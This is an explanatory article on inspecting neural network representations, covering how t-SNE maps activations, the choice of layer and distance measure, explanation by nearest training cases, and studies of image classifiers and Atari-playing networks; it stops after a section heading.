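# Visualising learned representations with t-SNE and explaining neural network decisions by similar examples

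## Learned representations and two ways of inspecting them

A neural network classifier sorts inputs such as photographs, sentences or patient records into classes. Its designers choose a sequence of arithmetic steps, and training adjusts the numbers in those steps, called weights, until the outputs match the labels on a set of examples. The trained network may be very accurate but give no readable reason for its outputs. However, it turns each input into a list of numbers before producing an output, and inputs with similar lists usually get similar outputs.

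Researchers commonly present those lists in two ways. They can draw a whole collection of them as points on a flat map, most often with t-SNE, an algorithm that tries to keep close neighbours close. Or they can take a single prediction and show the training examples whose lists most resemble the input's. Both methods use the same lists, and people often use them together, but to answer different questions.

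### From an input to a class score

A network consists of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and usually applies a simple non-linear function to the sums, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each resulting number is an activation, and the vector of all the layer's activations for a given input is the input's representation at that layer. Representations are also called "features" or "embeddings", as *Linguistic Collapse* (2024), a paper on language models, notes.

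Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, write a classifier in two parts. Everything before the final layer is a function h, which turns an input x into a representation h(x) with p entries. The final layer is linear. It has a weight matrix W with one row for each of the C classes, and a vector b of constants (the biases), and it computes W h(x) + b. The result is C numbers, one class score per class, and the network's answer is the class with the largest score. To turn scores into probabilities, a function called softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the full classifier is

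softmax(W h(x) + b).

Suppose a network has only two activations in its last hidden layer, and for some photograph they are h = (2, 1). Let the row of W for "cat" be (1, 0), the row for "dog" be (0, 1), and the biases be zero. The scores are then 2 for cat and 1 for dog, which softmax turns into about 73% and 27%. Real representations often have hundreds or thousands of entries, but the last step works the same way. Computing h is the difficult part, and people cannot read the result.

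### Why distance can carry meaning

The final step depends on the input only through h(x), so two photographs with identical representations get identical probabilities, however much their pixels differ. Nearly identical representations give similar scores. For class c, the scores of two inputs x and x′ differ by w_c · (h(x) − h(x′)), where w_c is the row of W for that class, and the size of this difference is at most the length of w_c times the distance between the two representations. However, two inputs with the same scores can have very different representations, because a representation usually has more entries than there are classes and W therefore ignores differences in some directions.

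Papyan and colleagues found a much tighter link between distance and decision. They trained 480 image classifiers, covering three network designs and seven standard datasets, and kept training them long after they labelled almost every training image correctly. In this late phase, the representations of training images from each class moved closer to their average, the class mean. The class means, measured from their common centre, approached equal lengths and equal angles to one another, and the rows of W came to point in the same directions as these means. Papyan and colleagues called this pattern neural collapse. As a result, the network comes closer to simply picking the class whose mean is nearest to h(x).

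The algebra behind that rule is short. Take the common centre as the origin and write m_c for the mean of class c. Then

‖h − m_c‖² = ‖h‖² − 2 h · m_c + ‖m_c‖².

The first term on the right is the same for every class, and so is the last when all the means have equal length. The class with the smallest distance therefore has the largest h · m_c. The class score measures this product when w_c points along m_c and the biases account for the shift of origin. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) relies on this alignment when it uses the rows of W as a proxy for the geometry of the class means.

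For a network in this state, "the input lies close to the malignant cases" nearly describes the computation. It is less clear how many networks reach this state. Papyan and colleagues used the same number of training images in every class, and *Linguistic Collapse* lists noise-free labels and continued training after the error reaches zero among the conditions. Pointing to a particular example also explains less about a prediction in this state, because the rule depends on class means. As the examples of a class close in on a single point, their distances from a new input become almost equal, and it matters less and less which one is nearest.

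### The choice of layer and measure

The nearest neighbour of an input is the training example whose representation is closest to the input's, and its k nearest neighbours are the k closest examples. A nearest neighbour shown to explain a prediction is called a nearest case. These definitions also require choosing a layer to take the representations from and a measure of closeness, and either choice can change which examples are nearest.

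An interactive demonstration in cleverhans' *How to know when machine learning does not know* (2019) shows that an input's nearest training points can depend on the layer. The reader drags a slider that gradually alters an input to fool a small network. As the alteration grows, the input moves close to training points of a wrong class, first at the output layer, then at the layer before it, and last at the earliest layer. Partway along the slider, the input therefore has neighbours from the wrong class at later layers and from the right class at earlier ones.

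Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two vectors, the square root of the summed squared differences between their entries. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between them, so it ignores their lengths. If an input has representation (1, 1) and two training examples have representations (1, 0) and (10, 10), the Euclidean distances are 1 and about 12.7, so (1, 0) is the nearest neighbour. By cosine similarity, (10, 10) is the most similar because it points in the same direction as the input.

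A network's outputs alone do not determine the distances between its internal representations. If we multiply the first entry of every representation by 100 and divide the first column of W by 100, every class score stays the same, but the first entry now dominates both measures and the nearest neighbours may change completely. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied this kind of rescaling in linear models trained with a penalty on large weights (regularisation). The cosine similarities were not unique in some of these models, and in others they were an unintended result of the form of the penalty. They expect similar hidden effects in deep networks, which combine several kinds of regularisation, and warn against using cosine similarity blindly.

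*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) accepts the result but attributes the problem to a mismatch between the training objective and the measure. If training holds all vectors to length 1, they can no longer be rescaled. Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance then also rank neighbours identically, because the squared distance between two such vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine. The paper agrees that the warning is correct for models trained on plain dot products. The final step of an ordinary classifier is a dot product, so the warning seems to apply there too, and which training examples count as nearest would depend partly on details of training that do not show in the predictions.

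### Two questions, and explanations after the fact

One can ask what a neural network has learned overall, or why it gave a particular output for a particular input. A map of ten thousand medical scans might show that the network groups them by the machine that took them, which bears on the first question. A patient who wants to know why the network called her own scan malignant is asking the second question, and a pattern across ten thousand scans may or may not help her.

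Lipton's (2016) classification in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* distinguishes the two. It first separates transparency from post-hoc explanation. Transparency concerns how a model works, including whether a person could step through the entire calculation, whether each part has an intuitive meaning, and whether the training algorithm comes with guarantees. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that someone produces after training, without changing the model. It can be informative without making the mechanism clear, and it is attractive because it does not reduce the model's accuracy.

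Lipton lists four post-hoc methods. Text explanations put a decision into words. Local explanations describe what the output depends on near one input, for example by highlighting the pixels whose alteration would change the output most. People use visualisation "in the hope of determining qualitatively what a model has learned", and Lipton's first example of it is t-SNE. Explanation by example reports, next to a prediction, the training examples that the model represents most similarly to the input, as measured by hidden-layer activations. In Lipton's illustration, a model classifies a tumour as malignant because it represents the tumour very similarly to certain other tumours. Doctors similarly cite case studies to support a treatment.

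These methods are easily confused. Owen Shen, who follows Lipton's scheme in The Gradient's *Interpretability in Machine Learning*, merges visualisation with local explanations and asks of both what was important to the model's decision, although t-SNE maps were not designed to answer that question. Someone who sees the dot for one scan surrounded by malignant dots on a map can similarly mistake the surrounding dots for the reason behind the diagnosis. Shen considers explanation by example useful, but far from sufficient for understanding a model.

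An explanation is faithful if it reflects what actually determined the model's output, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can have one property without the other. Lipton describes a system in which a second model learns to explain a game-playing agent's strategy in words by imitating human players' explanations. The second model is trained to match those explanations, so its own "may not faithfully describe the agent's decisions, however plausible they appear". Lipton warns more generally that anyone who tunes explanations to satisfy an audience may end up, deliberately or not, with "misleading but plausible explanations". People also give such explanations. For example, when colleges credit admissions decisions to "leadership" or "originality", this often disguises racial or gender discrimination.

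Nearest cases can mislead, even though they look safer than generated text because they are real examples with real labels. The later magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes a hypothetical dataset in which basketballs are the only orange objects, so a classifier may learn to label anything orange a basketball. If such a classifier were given a picture of an orange, the nearest cases would presumably be basketballs. A viewer would probably conclude that the classifier had relied on the round shape, when it had actually relied on the colour. According to the article, discussion of visualisations has focused on form and appeal and still lacks "a rigorous standard of correctness".

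### Where explanation by example comes from

The idea of justifying an answer by a similar past case predates its use on neural networks and comes from case-based reasoning, a branch of artificial intelligence. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, define this as solving a new problem by remembering a similar earlier situation and reusing knowledge of it. They trace its roots to Roger Schank's 1982 work on memory and reminding, and name Janet Kolodner's CYRUS, built at Yale, as the first such system. CYRUS answered questions about the travels and meetings of the former US Secretary of State Cyrus Vance. In one of their examples, a patient reminds a physician of another treated two weeks earlier, and the physician reuses that diagnosis. They add that the patients should resemble each other in important symptoms rather than hair colour, a condition that applies to any method that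 explains by similar cases.

A case-based system can explain its answer by showing the user the cases it retrieved. The paper on *CogCBR*, a case-based system that screens people's gait for signs of neurodegenerative disease, calls such explanations intrinsic because the retrieved cases also produced the answer. *CBR in Context* (1996), an overview of the field, stated that neural networks could not explain their decisions, and counted it an advantage of case-based systems that users could look at the actual precedents.

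In 1999, Rich Caruana and colleagues proposed explaining a neural network's predictions by showing similar training cases. *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* (Keane and Kenny, 2019) describes the method. The network predicted which pneumonia patients would die. To explain a prediction, the system computed the Euclidean distance between the patient's hidden-layer activations and those of every training case, then returned the closest cases. The explanation is post-hoc because the system retrieved these cases after the network had made its prediction, and it does not establish whether they had anything to do with that prediction.

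A group at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology reached a similar design in the same year. It compared cases on their original input features and used the network only to weight those features. One weighting method set a feature to zero, measured how much the prediction changed, and averaged the change over the training set. Keane and Kenny consider the Korean work more complete because it tested several weightings against each other, whereas the 1999 pneumonia paper gave no detailed results and reported no trials with users. Later reviews still tend to credit Caruana's paper, sometimes together with the Bayesian Case Model (2014) of Been Kim, Cynthia Rudin and Julie Shah, a statistical model that learns prototypes, or examples that represent a whole group. Keane and Kenny found 21 distinct systems that pair a network with case-based explanation among 1,102 search results.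 Fewer than five of the papers they examined had adequately tested whether the cases made a model easier for people to interpret.

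## How t-SNE turns activations into a two-dimensional map

A representation with 512 entries is a point in 512-dimensional space, which has too many dimensions to draw. t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) gives each such point a position on a flat map. *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008) presented it as an improvement on SNE, which Hinton and Sam Roweis had published in 2002. The algorithm turns the distances between representations into probabilities that describe which points are neighbours. It also computes neighbour probabilities from the distances on the map, then moves the map points to bring the two sets of probabilities closer together. It uses no class labels. It produces no formula for converting a representation into a position, so placing a new input on an existing map requires an extra procedure.

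### Neighbour probabilities and perplexity

Write h_1, …, h_n for the representations of n inputs. For each point i, t-SNE centres a Gaussian (a bell curve) of width σ_i on h_i and computes

p(j|i) = exp(−‖h_i − h_j‖² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(−‖h_i − h_k‖² / 2σ_i²).

This is the probability of picking j as i's neighbour if each other point is picked with probability proportional to the height of the curve at that point. A point cannot be its own neighbour, so p(i|i) = 0.

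Suppose a point has a width of 1 and three neighbours at squared distances 1, 4 and 9. The exponentials are 0.607, 0.135 and 0.011, which add up to 0.753. Dividing each by this total gives probabilities of about 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. The farthest neighbour is three times as far away as the nearest, but its probability is less than a fiftieth as large.

The user does not set the widths directly. Instead, the user chooses a perplexity, and the algorithm finds the width that produces it for each point. The perplexity of point i is

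Perp_i = 2^(H_i), where H_i = −Σ_j p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i).

H_i is the entropy of the probabilities in bits, which measures how evenly they are spread. Van der Maaten and Hinton describe perplexity as a smooth measure of the effective number of neighbours. Three equally likely neighbours would give a perplexity of 3. In the example, the nearest point has most of the probability, so the entropy is about 0.79 bits and the perplexity is about 1.7.

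If the user asks for a perplexity of 2, a curve of width 1 is too narrow. A width of 2 gives a perplexity of about 2.8, which is too high. The algorithm tries 1.5, gets about 2.5, and keeps halving the interval until it settles near 1.16. The search works because perplexity rises steadily with width. Points in denser regions end up with narrower curves.

This adjustment removes some information about distance. Doubling every distance doubles every width and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Adding the same constant to every squared distance also leaves them unchanged, because the extra factor cancels in the fraction. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) use this in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* to prove that a map with clear clusters can come from data with almost none.

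The probabilities need not be mutual. An isolated point may have its nearest neighbour in a dense group, while that neighbour has many closer points of its own. t-SNE averages the two directions:

p_ij = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n.

All the p_ij add up to 1. Van der Maaten and Hinton considered using one common width instead, but an outlier would then have tiny similarities to every other point, and its position on the map would hardly affect the result. With the average, each point's similarities add up to more than 1/(2n), so even an outlier's position noticeably affects the result.

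### The crowding problem and the heavy tail

The original SNE also used a Gaussian to turn distances on the map into similarities. Points on its maps tended to bunch up in the middle because a flat map has too little room, which van der Maaten and Hinton call the crowding problem. In ten dimensions, eleven points can all lie at the same distance from one another, but on a flat map at most three can. Doubling a ball's radius in ten dimensions multiplies its volume by 1,024, while doubling a circle's radius multiplies its area by only 4. A point in ten dimensions can therefore have far more moderately distant neighbours than the map can fit at a matching distance.

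If the map places close neighbours at the right distance, it has to place many moderately distant points too far away. In SNE, each of these points then exerts a small pull, and there are so many that the pulls add up, drawing the points towards the centre and closing the gaps between groups.

t-SNE replaces the Gaussian on the map with a curve that falls off much more slowly. If y_i is the map position of point i, then

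w_ij = 1 / (1 + ‖y_i − y_j‖²) and q_ij = w_ij / Z, where Z = Σ_{k≠l} w_kl.

The curve is Student's t-distribution with one degree of freedom, which gives t-SNE its "t". It has a heavy tail, meaning that it falls slowly at large distances. Before division by the total, SNE's Gaussian exp(−d²) falls to 0.9 at a map distance d of 0.32 and the t-curve at 0.33, so close neighbours stay about as close as in SNE. The Gaussian falls to 0.01 at a distance of 2.1, but the t-curve only at 9.9. A pair with low similarity can therefore be almost five times farther apart on the map, which leaves more room for moderately distant points.

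According to *FUnc-SNE* (Lambert, Couplet and colleagues, 2024), the mismatch between the two curves widens gaps between clusters but also breaks up continuous sheets of data "like dry soil". *On the continuum limit of t-SNE for data visualization* (Calder, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference between SNE and t-SNE mathematically, by studying what the objective becomes for smooth maps as the number of points grows and the neighbourhoods shrink. In this limit, t-SNE's penalty for stretching the data grows only logarithmically, while SNE's grows with the square of the stretch, which strongly discourages the abrupt changes needed between clusters.

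### Why separating neighbours costs more

t-SNE measures the disagreement between the two sets of similarities by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how one probability distribution differs from another:

C = Σ_{i≠j} p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij).

C is zero when every q_ij equals p_ij and positive otherwise. It penalises placing true neighbours far apart more than placing distant points close together. Consider a simplified case with only four pairs, two of true neighbours with p = 0.49 each and two of distant points with p = 0.01 each, where the q values are rescaled to add up to 1. If a map's only error is to place one pair of neighbours as far apart as the distant pairs, C is about 1.25. If its only error is to place one distant pair as close together as the neighbours, C is about 0.35.

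This is because p_ij multiplies each term. A pair with a large p and a small q adds a lot to C, while a pair with a small p adds almost nothing by itself, whatever its q. Placing dissimilar points close together raises C only because the q values must add up to 1, so a higher q for those pairs leaves less for true neighbours. Calder and colleagues regard this imbalance as part of the design, since it protects local neighbourhoods and allows distortion at larger scales. Even when C is low, some adjacent dots may therefore have considerably different representations.

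### The gradient as attraction and repulsion

Kobak and Berens (2019), in *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics*, rewrite the objective in a way that separates two forces. Because log q_ij = log w_ij − log Z, and the p_ij add up to 1,

C = constant + Σ_{i≠j} p_ij log(1 + ‖y_i − y_j‖²) + log Z.

The sum gets smaller when points with a positive p_ij move closer, so it pulls neighbours together. The log Z term gets smaller when any two points move apart, so it pushes all points away from each other, including neighbours.

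To move the points, the algorithm needs the gradient, the direction in which C rises fastest. Differentiating log(1 + ‖y_i − y_j‖²) with respect to y_i gives 2w_ij(y_i − y_j), and each pair occurs twice in the sum, so the attraction contributes 4p_ij w_ij(y_i − y_j). The same steps applied to log Z give −4q_ij w_ij(y_i − y_j). Together,

∂C/∂y_i = 4 Σ_j (p_ij − q_ij) w_ij (y_i − y_j).

The algorithm moves each point against its gradient. *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (2026) explains that the attractive part therefore shifts y_i towards y_j, even though the formula contains y_i − y_j. The two points move together if p_ij is larger than q_ij, which means the pair is less similar on the map than it should be, and move apart if p_ij is smaller.

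The factor w_ij also changes how the pull depends on distance. In SNE the attraction grows as two points separate, like the pull of a spring. In t-SNE it is proportional to d/(1 + d²) for a map distance d, which peaks at d = 1 and falls to about a fifth of that peak by d = 10. Neighbours that end up far apart on the map therefore still attract each other, but only weakly.

### Gradient descent and early exaggeration

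Van der Maaten and Hinton started with the map points at small random positions around the origin and repeated one update 1,000 times:

Y(t) = Y(t−1) − η ∂C/∂Y + α (Y(t−1) − Y(t−2)).

Here Y(t) stands for all the map positions after step t. The learning rate η sets the size of the steps. The momentum α, which was 0.5 for the first 250 steps and 0.8 afterwards, adds part of the previous movement. (The 2008 paper prints a plus sign before η, but lowering C requires a minus.)

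"Visualizing Data using t-SNE" also multiplies every p_ij by 4 during the first 50 steps, a technique called early exaggeration. The p values then add up to 4 while the q values still add up to 1, so attraction outweighs repulsion for almost all neighbours. Groups contract into tight clumps with empty space around them, and whole clumps can move past one another before the map settles. The usual setting is now a factor of 12 for 250 steps.

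The final map depends on where the points start, because the objective is not convex. It has many local minima, and gradient descent may stop in one that is not the lowest. Van der Maaten and Hinton acknowledged this as a major weakness but found that the quality of the map varied little from run to run.

The original algorithm compares every pair of points at every step, which makes it impractical for much more than 10,000 points. Most implementations now set p(j|i) to zero except for each point's nearest neighbours, whose number is about three times the perplexity (*Cluster and then Embed*, 2025). To calculate the repulsion, van der Maaten's *Accelerating t-SNE using Tree-Based Algorithms* (2014) used the Barnes-Hut method from physics, which treats a distant group of points as a single point. The number of calculations then grows roughly as n log n instead of n², which makes maps of millions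 of points possible.

The first maps showed images described by their raw pixels. Van der Maaten and Hinton's map of 6,000 handwritten digits separated the ten digits almost perfectly, although they used the labels only to colour the dots. Many of the dots in the wrong group represented distorted digits that are hard for people to read. In a map of objects each photographed from 72 angles, the images of many objects formed closed loops in the order of rotation.

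Van der Maaten and Hinton expected t-SNE to have more difficulty with data that vary in very many independent ways, because straight-line distance is then a poor guide to similarity, even among near neighbours. They suggested partly addressing this by running t-SNE on a neural network's representations, which can describe such data more simply. Mapping a trained classifier's activations follows this approach, but the map shows how the network arranges the inputs, which may differ greatly from how they are arranged by pixel values.

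### What the settings change

Perplexity controls how far the attraction reaches. Van der Maaten and Hinton gave 5 to 50 as typical values and described the results as fairly robust. The manual page for scikit-learn's *TSNE*, a widely used implementation, warns that different values can give significantly different results. Both descriptions fit some data. Kobak and Berens mapped 23,822 cells from mouse brains by their gene activity and got similar maps at perplexities of 20, 50 and 80. At 238, or 1% of the number of cells, related cell types formed large groups and some fine detail disappeared. Lambert and colleagues mapped a sheet bent into an S and found that changing the perplexity changed where the map tore the sheet. Changing only the number of points sampled from the sheet also made the maps look almost unrelated.

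A large perplexity can also misplace small groups. If a class has 20 examples and the perplexity is 100, its points will be attracted to those of other classes too. Kobak and Berens saw this effect place rare but very distinct cell types in the middle of a map.

The starting positions mostly affect the arrangement of large structures. In Kobak and Linderman (2021), *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP*, a random start turned 7,000 points from a slightly noisy circle into a knot. Starting from principal component analysis (PCA), which projects the data onto the directions in which they vary most, recovered the circle. On three large sets of cell data, the correlation between distances in the original space and on the map was 0.18 to 0.36 with a random start and 0.28 to 0.66 with a PCA start. They also compared maps of random subsamples with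 the map of the full data. The correlation of positions was 0.06 to 0.33 with a random start and 0.92 to 0.98 with a PCA start.

When t-SNE starts from random positions, much of the layout depends on the random seed, the number that fixes the computer's random choices. Fixing the seed lets someone else reproduce the picture, but it does not make the arrangement more meaningful. A PCA start removes most of this dependence, though it may impose some structure on the result. Kobak and Berens found that it did not make t-SNE worse at preserving near neighbours, and they argue that a random start also imposes an arbitrary structure.

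People also often use PCA to reduce the number of dimensions in the representations before running t-SNE, which speeds up the distance calculations and removes some noise. Van der Maaten and Hinton reduced their data to 30 dimensions, and scikit-learn's documentation recommends about 50 when the number of features is very high. Kobak and Berens found that this reduction had little effect on their maps. De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, caution that it can alter the result, especially when the discarded dimensions hold a large share of the variance. The two uses of PCA are independent, so a map can start from PCA positions without reducing the data first.

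The learning rate matters more as the data grow. Too low a rate can leave a large map unfinished, with single clusters broken into pieces. Kobak and Berens recommend a rate of n/12, where n is the number of data points, whenever that exceeds 200. Scikit-learn defines the rate differently, so the number must be divided by 4 there, which its automatic setting does. Defaults still differ between programs and can produce quite different maps. For example, the documented default for NVIDIA's *TSNE*, a version for graphics processors, is to start from random positions.

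| Setting | Van der Maaten and Hinton | scikit-learn | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Starting positions | random | PCA | random |
| Early exaggeration | 4 for 50 steps | 12 for 250 steps | 12 for 250 steps |
| Total steps | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Learning rate | 100, then adaptive | n/48, at least 50 | 200, adaptive |

### What PCA and UMAP preserve

PCA can also produce the map itself, by plotting activations along their two directions of greatest variance. Each axis is a fixed weighted sum of activations, so the same formula can place any new input on the map. Because large distances dominate variance, PCA shows the broad arrangement of the data well but fine groups poorly. Points that overlap on the map may be far apart along directions it leaves out.

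Kobak and Berens measured this difference on 15,500 artificial points in 50 dimensions, which formed 15 clusters within three larger classes. With default settings and a random start, t-SNE kept 13% of each point's ten nearest neighbours, and PCA kept almost none. PCA kept all of the nearest-neighbour relations between cluster centres, while t-SNE kept 23%. The correlation between original distances and map distances was 0.85 for PCA and 0.51 for t-SNE. All 15 clusters were visible on the t-SNE map, but most of the dots nearest to a given dot were not among its ten nearest neighbours in the original space.

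UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection), which appeared in 2018, is the main alternative to t-SNE. Like t-SNE, it pulls neighbours together and pushes other points apart, but it estimates the repulsion from a small random sample of pairs at each step. Attraction is stronger relative to repulsion than in t-SNE, so UMAP's clusters are more compact, with more white space between them. Kobak and Berens obtained similar pictures from t-SNE by keeping an exaggeration factor of about 4 after the early phase, instead of switching exaggeration off.

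Kobak and Linderman attributed UMAP's reputed advantage over t-SNE in preserving large-scale structure to different starting positions. The original comparison started UMAP from Laplacian eigenmaps, a method that lays out points from a graph of their neighbours, but started t-SNE at random. The two methods performed similarly when given the same kind of start, badly with random positions and well with informed ones. In Kobak and Berens's test on 1.3 million cells, a fast version of t-SNE took 14 minutes and UMAP took 56, so speed is not a clear reason to prefer UMAP for two-dimensional maps either.

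De Bodt and colleagues compared six methods on four datasets. t-SNE preserved near neighbours best, while PCA and multidimensional scaling, which fits all distances at once, preserved overall distances best. One dataset consisted of 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, each of which a language model had turned into a vector of 768 numbers. On this dataset, UMAP separated broad topics more clearly, while t-SNE brought out smaller ones, such as individual countries. The PCA map was blurry because its two directions captured only 6.6% of the variance.

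A t-SNE map can lose the information that a point lies between groups. In the genetic data shown by De Bodt and colleagues, people from Central and South America, many of whom have recent ancestry from several continents, lie between the groups for those continents on the PCA map. The researchers warn that t-SNE and UMAP may instead put a person of mixed ancestry inside one cluster. The same could presumably happen to an input that a network represents as halfway between two classes, so a PCA map is useful alongside a t-SNE map.

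### Plotting a layer of a network

Suppose someone wants to inspect a classifier with ten classes and 512 activations in its last hidden layer. That layer is the natural first choice because the network computes the class scores from those 512 activations alone. A separate map of an earlier layer can show which groupings exist before the network has finished separating the classes. Convolutional layers produce activations for many positions in an image, so the analyst also has to decide whether to average the activations over positions or concatenate them.

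The next step is to run perhaps 12,000 images through the trained network, with its weights fixed, and save each image's activations, true class, predicted class and any background information. Images from outside the training set are a fairer test, since a network may separate its training images unusually well. Sampling equal numbers per class keeps large classes from covering small ones on the map, but hides how common each class is. *Interpreting the Role of Visemes in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* (2025), which maps the representations of a speech-recognition network, takes 500 random samples for each viseme, a group of speech sounds that look alike on the lips.

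The measure of distance should match the question. Cosine distance makes sense when the lengths of the vectors are irrelevant to the question. In an ordinary classifier, the lengths can affect the class scores, which is a reason to try Euclidean distance as well. That paper uses cosine distance on the grounds that Euclidean distance works badly in many dimensions, but cosine distance has the same problem because it amounts to Euclidean distance between vectors rescaled to the same length.

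PCA then reduces the 512 activations to about 50 numbers, and the analyst checks how much variance remains. If much of it is lost, t-SNE can use all 512 activations instead. Reasonable settings for t-SNE are a perplexity of 30, starting positions from PCA, an exaggeration of 12 for the first 250 steps and at least 1,000 steps in total. For 12,000 points, the learning rate is 1,000 in most programs and 250 in scikit-learn. De Bodt and colleagues advise leaving technical settings like these at their defaults in most cases and varying the perplexity, which changes what the map shows. A second map with a perplexity of 120, or 1% of the number of points, would show whether the large groups form differently. For much larger collections, Kobak and Berens keep the perplexity at 30 and raise the exaggeration used after the early phase to about 4.

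Running t-SNE several times with different seeds shows which features of the map are stable. The viseme study made three such runs and chose plots with low Kullback-Leibler divergence, good preservation of neighbours and visual appeal. The divergence is a sensible way to compare runs with the same perplexity, but not runs with different perplexities, because changing the perplexity changes the target distribution. Choosing by visual appeal is riskier because people tend to prefer maps with well-separated classes, which can make a network seem to separate the classes better than it does.

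The plot needs the same scale in both directions, since stretching it would distort the distances. De Bodt and colleagues recommend leaving out tick marks and axis labels, because a t-SNE map can be rotated freely and its axes mean nothing. Small, partly transparent dots drawn in random order keep one class from hiding another.

The dots are coloured after they are placed, so colour does not affect their positions. Colouring them by predicted class shows how the network's answers divide the map. Colouring them by true class shows where those answers are wrong, for example where a few dots of one class sit inside another's group. Colouring them by background information, such as the hospital or scanner that produced each image, can expose a grouping unrelated to the classes. Anyone who publishes the map should report the layer, the number of inputs, the distance measure, the program version,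 all the settings and the share of nearest neighbours that the map preserves.

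## What maps of activations have shown about trained networks

Some people explore maps of activations without a firm hypothesis and notice an unexpected group, a wrong label or a duplicated image, which they can then check. Others use a map to illustrate a result they have already established by other means. But sometimes the map is the only evidence for a conclusion about the network.

De Bodt and colleagues defend using maps for exploration and illustration. They compare a map to a microscope because it can reveal things nobody thought to look for. They mention maps that revealed clusters of retracted papers, incorrect labels and duplicated samples. In their view, an idea that comes from a map still needs a separate test. Studies of neural networks vary widely in whether they include such a test.

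### Image classifiers before and after training

In 2016, papers that included a map of activations typically used it only as an illustration. Rauber, Fadel and colleagues used maps to investigate fairly small image classifiers in *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*. They trained two designs on three standard datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object). One design had four hidden layers of 1,000 activations each. The other was a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. Its last hidden layer had 512 activations.

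They ran t-SNE on the activations for 2,000 images at a time. To measure how well a map separated the classes, they calculated the share of each dot's six nearest neighbours on the map that belonged to the same class as the dot, and averaged this over all the dots. They called the average the neighbourhood hit.

| Dataset | What the map shows | Neighbourhood hit |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | raw pixels | 89% |
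| MNIST | four-layer network, last hidden layer, untrained | 84% |
| MNIST | four-layer network, last hidden layer, trained | 98% |
| SVHN | four-layer network, last hidden layer, untrained | 21% |
| SVHN | four-layer network, first hidden layer, trained | 53% |
| SVHN | four-layer network, last hidden layer, trained | 67% |
| SVHN | convolutional network, last hidden layer, trained | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | convolutional network, last hidden layer, trained | 53% |

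On MNIST, a map of an untrained network's activations, produced with random weights, grouped the digits almost as well as a map of the pixels. Groups on a trained network's map may come from the data rather than from training, so a map of the untrained network is a useful comparison. On SVHN, most of the separation came from training, and the separation was greater in the last hidden layer than in the first.

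In the SVHN maps, each digit unexpectedly formed two groups. Rauber and colleagues found dark digits on light backgrounds in one group and light digits on dark backgrounds in the other. They suspected that this irrelevant difference made the task harder. To test this, they used edge detection to turn the images into bright outlines, which look much the same in both cases, and trained networks of the same designs on these outlines. Accuracy rose by 3.96 percentage points for the four-layer network and 0.65 for the convolutional one, and the double groups disappeared. This supports their explanation, though edge detection also removes colour and gradual changes in lighting, which may account for some of the gain.

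Rauber and colleagues found a labelling error using a map of SVHN training images. The convolutional network had misclassified only two of the images, and one of these had the wrong label. A list of the network's errors would have led to the same image, but it would not have included two 7s that the network classified correctly and that lay next to the 1s on the map. They took these 7s as a possible sign of overfitting, in which a network adapts to its training images in a way that may fail on similar new ones, but warned against relying on a few dots.

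They also drew maps in which each dot was a neuron, the unit that produces one activation. The distance between two neurons was 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between their activations across images. The neurons most useful for telling 8s from other digits were scattered over the map before training on MNIST but lay close together afterwards. On SVHN, one neuron responded mainly to 3s on light backgrounds, and also to a 5 that looked like a 3. Maps of this kind show which neurons vary together, but testing whether the network needs a particular neuron to recognise a 3 would require switching that neuron off.

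### Game-playing networks

DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN) learned to play Atari video games from images of the screen. It estimates the total future reward for each possible action and normally picks the action with the highest estimate. DeepMind published a t-SNE map of the network's last hidden layer in 2015. In *Graying the black box* (2016), Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor studied such maps in detail for Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman. They recorded 120,000 game states, each with 512 activations, and coloured each state's dot by the network's reward estimates and by features such as the position of the ball.

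In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall, so that the ball gets above it and destroys many bricks safely. Several groups on the map contained states in which DQN was digging a tunnel on the left. Play stayed in these groups until the tunnel was finished, then moved to other groups.

One group of screens came from a bug in the emulator (the program that imitates the Atari console) that sometimes let the ball through an unfinished tunnel. Zahavy and colleagues concluded that the network's representation reflected how the game works and not only the pixels. However, these screens also look unusual, since the ball is above a wall with no complete opening, so the network may have grouped them by appearance.

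The maps also showed a possible flaw in DQN's design. The network takes several recent frames as input, and at the start of a game blank frames stand in for the missing ones. These opening states formed isolated groups with wrong reward estimates, so Zahavy and colleagues suggested trying copies of the first frame instead.

"Graying the black box" argues that DQN succeeds because it groups game states into a hierarchy, such as digging the tunnel first in Breakout and then keeping the ball above the wall. The recorded moves between groups support this description of how DQN plays, but they do not show that the grouping causes its success, because the study did not compare DQN with a network that lacked it. Some grouping by expected reward is also unsurprising, since DQN calculates its reward estimates from the layer being mapped.

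### Generated images in place of dots

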